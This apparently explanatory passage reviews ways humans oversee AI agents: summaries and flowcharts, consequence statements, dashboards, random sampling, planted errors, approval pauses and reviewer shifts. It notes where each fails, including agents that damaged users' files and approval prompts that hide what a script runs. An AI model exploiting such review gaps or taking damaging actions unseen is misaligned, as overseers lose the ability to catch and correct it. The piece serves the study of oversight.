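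A summary leaves fewer places to check and shortens each check, but it can leave out the detail that is wrong. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's main steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The questions differed between displays, so the figures are not directly comparable. But several people who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent visited the right website without showing that it copied the wrong price.

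Hossain and colleagues reduced this risk by building their consequence statements from recorded actions rather than the agent's own account. Their volunteers saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the software behind the statements detected 89% of 120 violations, so a real reviewer would sometimes see a statement that left out the problem. The statements also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the statement or the full log.

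A dashboard of several agents is also a kind of summary. It can show at once which agent has stopped or asked a question, and so prevent the missed requests that developers complain about. But an agent that does the wrong thing without stopping or asking will appear to be running normally.

### Sampling and planted errors

A reviewer who cannot read everything can read a random sample carefully. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often a system makes mistakes, but it is unlikely to stop a particular one. If a reviewer reads 10% of outputs and 20 in a week contain errors, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 88%. If only one output contains an error, the chance is 10%, however disastrous the error. The chances of catching an error are lower than these figures because the reviewer also has to recognise it.

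The estimate is valid only if the sample is random. If reviewers choose short or familiar outputs because they are easier to read, the system will probably look more reliable than it is.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether reviewers catch them. Unlike approval rates, this would provide a count of misses. It would also make errors more frequent, which may keep reviewers looking. But the result depends heavily on the errors chosen. A manager might conclude that reviewers catch three-quarters of errors after planting defects like the easiest ones in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, or almost none after planting defects like the hardest.

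### Pausing for approval

An approval pause makes a brief signal persistent, but the reviewer can judge only what the prompt shows. Most prompts in working products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

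The same work examined 290 reports of agents that had damaged users' files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A pause for approval can't protect users who find it so tiresome that they switch it off. The reports don't measure how often approval prevents damage, because people have little reason to report a file that an agent did not delete.

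Pausing only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money, would give the reviewer more time for each one. But the reviewer would not check the steps in between for errors, and some of those steps determine whether the final action is safe. In the invoice example, the harmful step was copying the raw data, which would not have triggered a pause. The request for approval to send the file would therefore need to show where its contents came from.

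*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends dividing long reviews into shifts and rotating people between tasks. Shifts would help most if detection does decline with time, but they require a handover. One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed could not remember what he or she had told an agent in another window, and a colleague who took over halfway through would never have known what the agent had been told.
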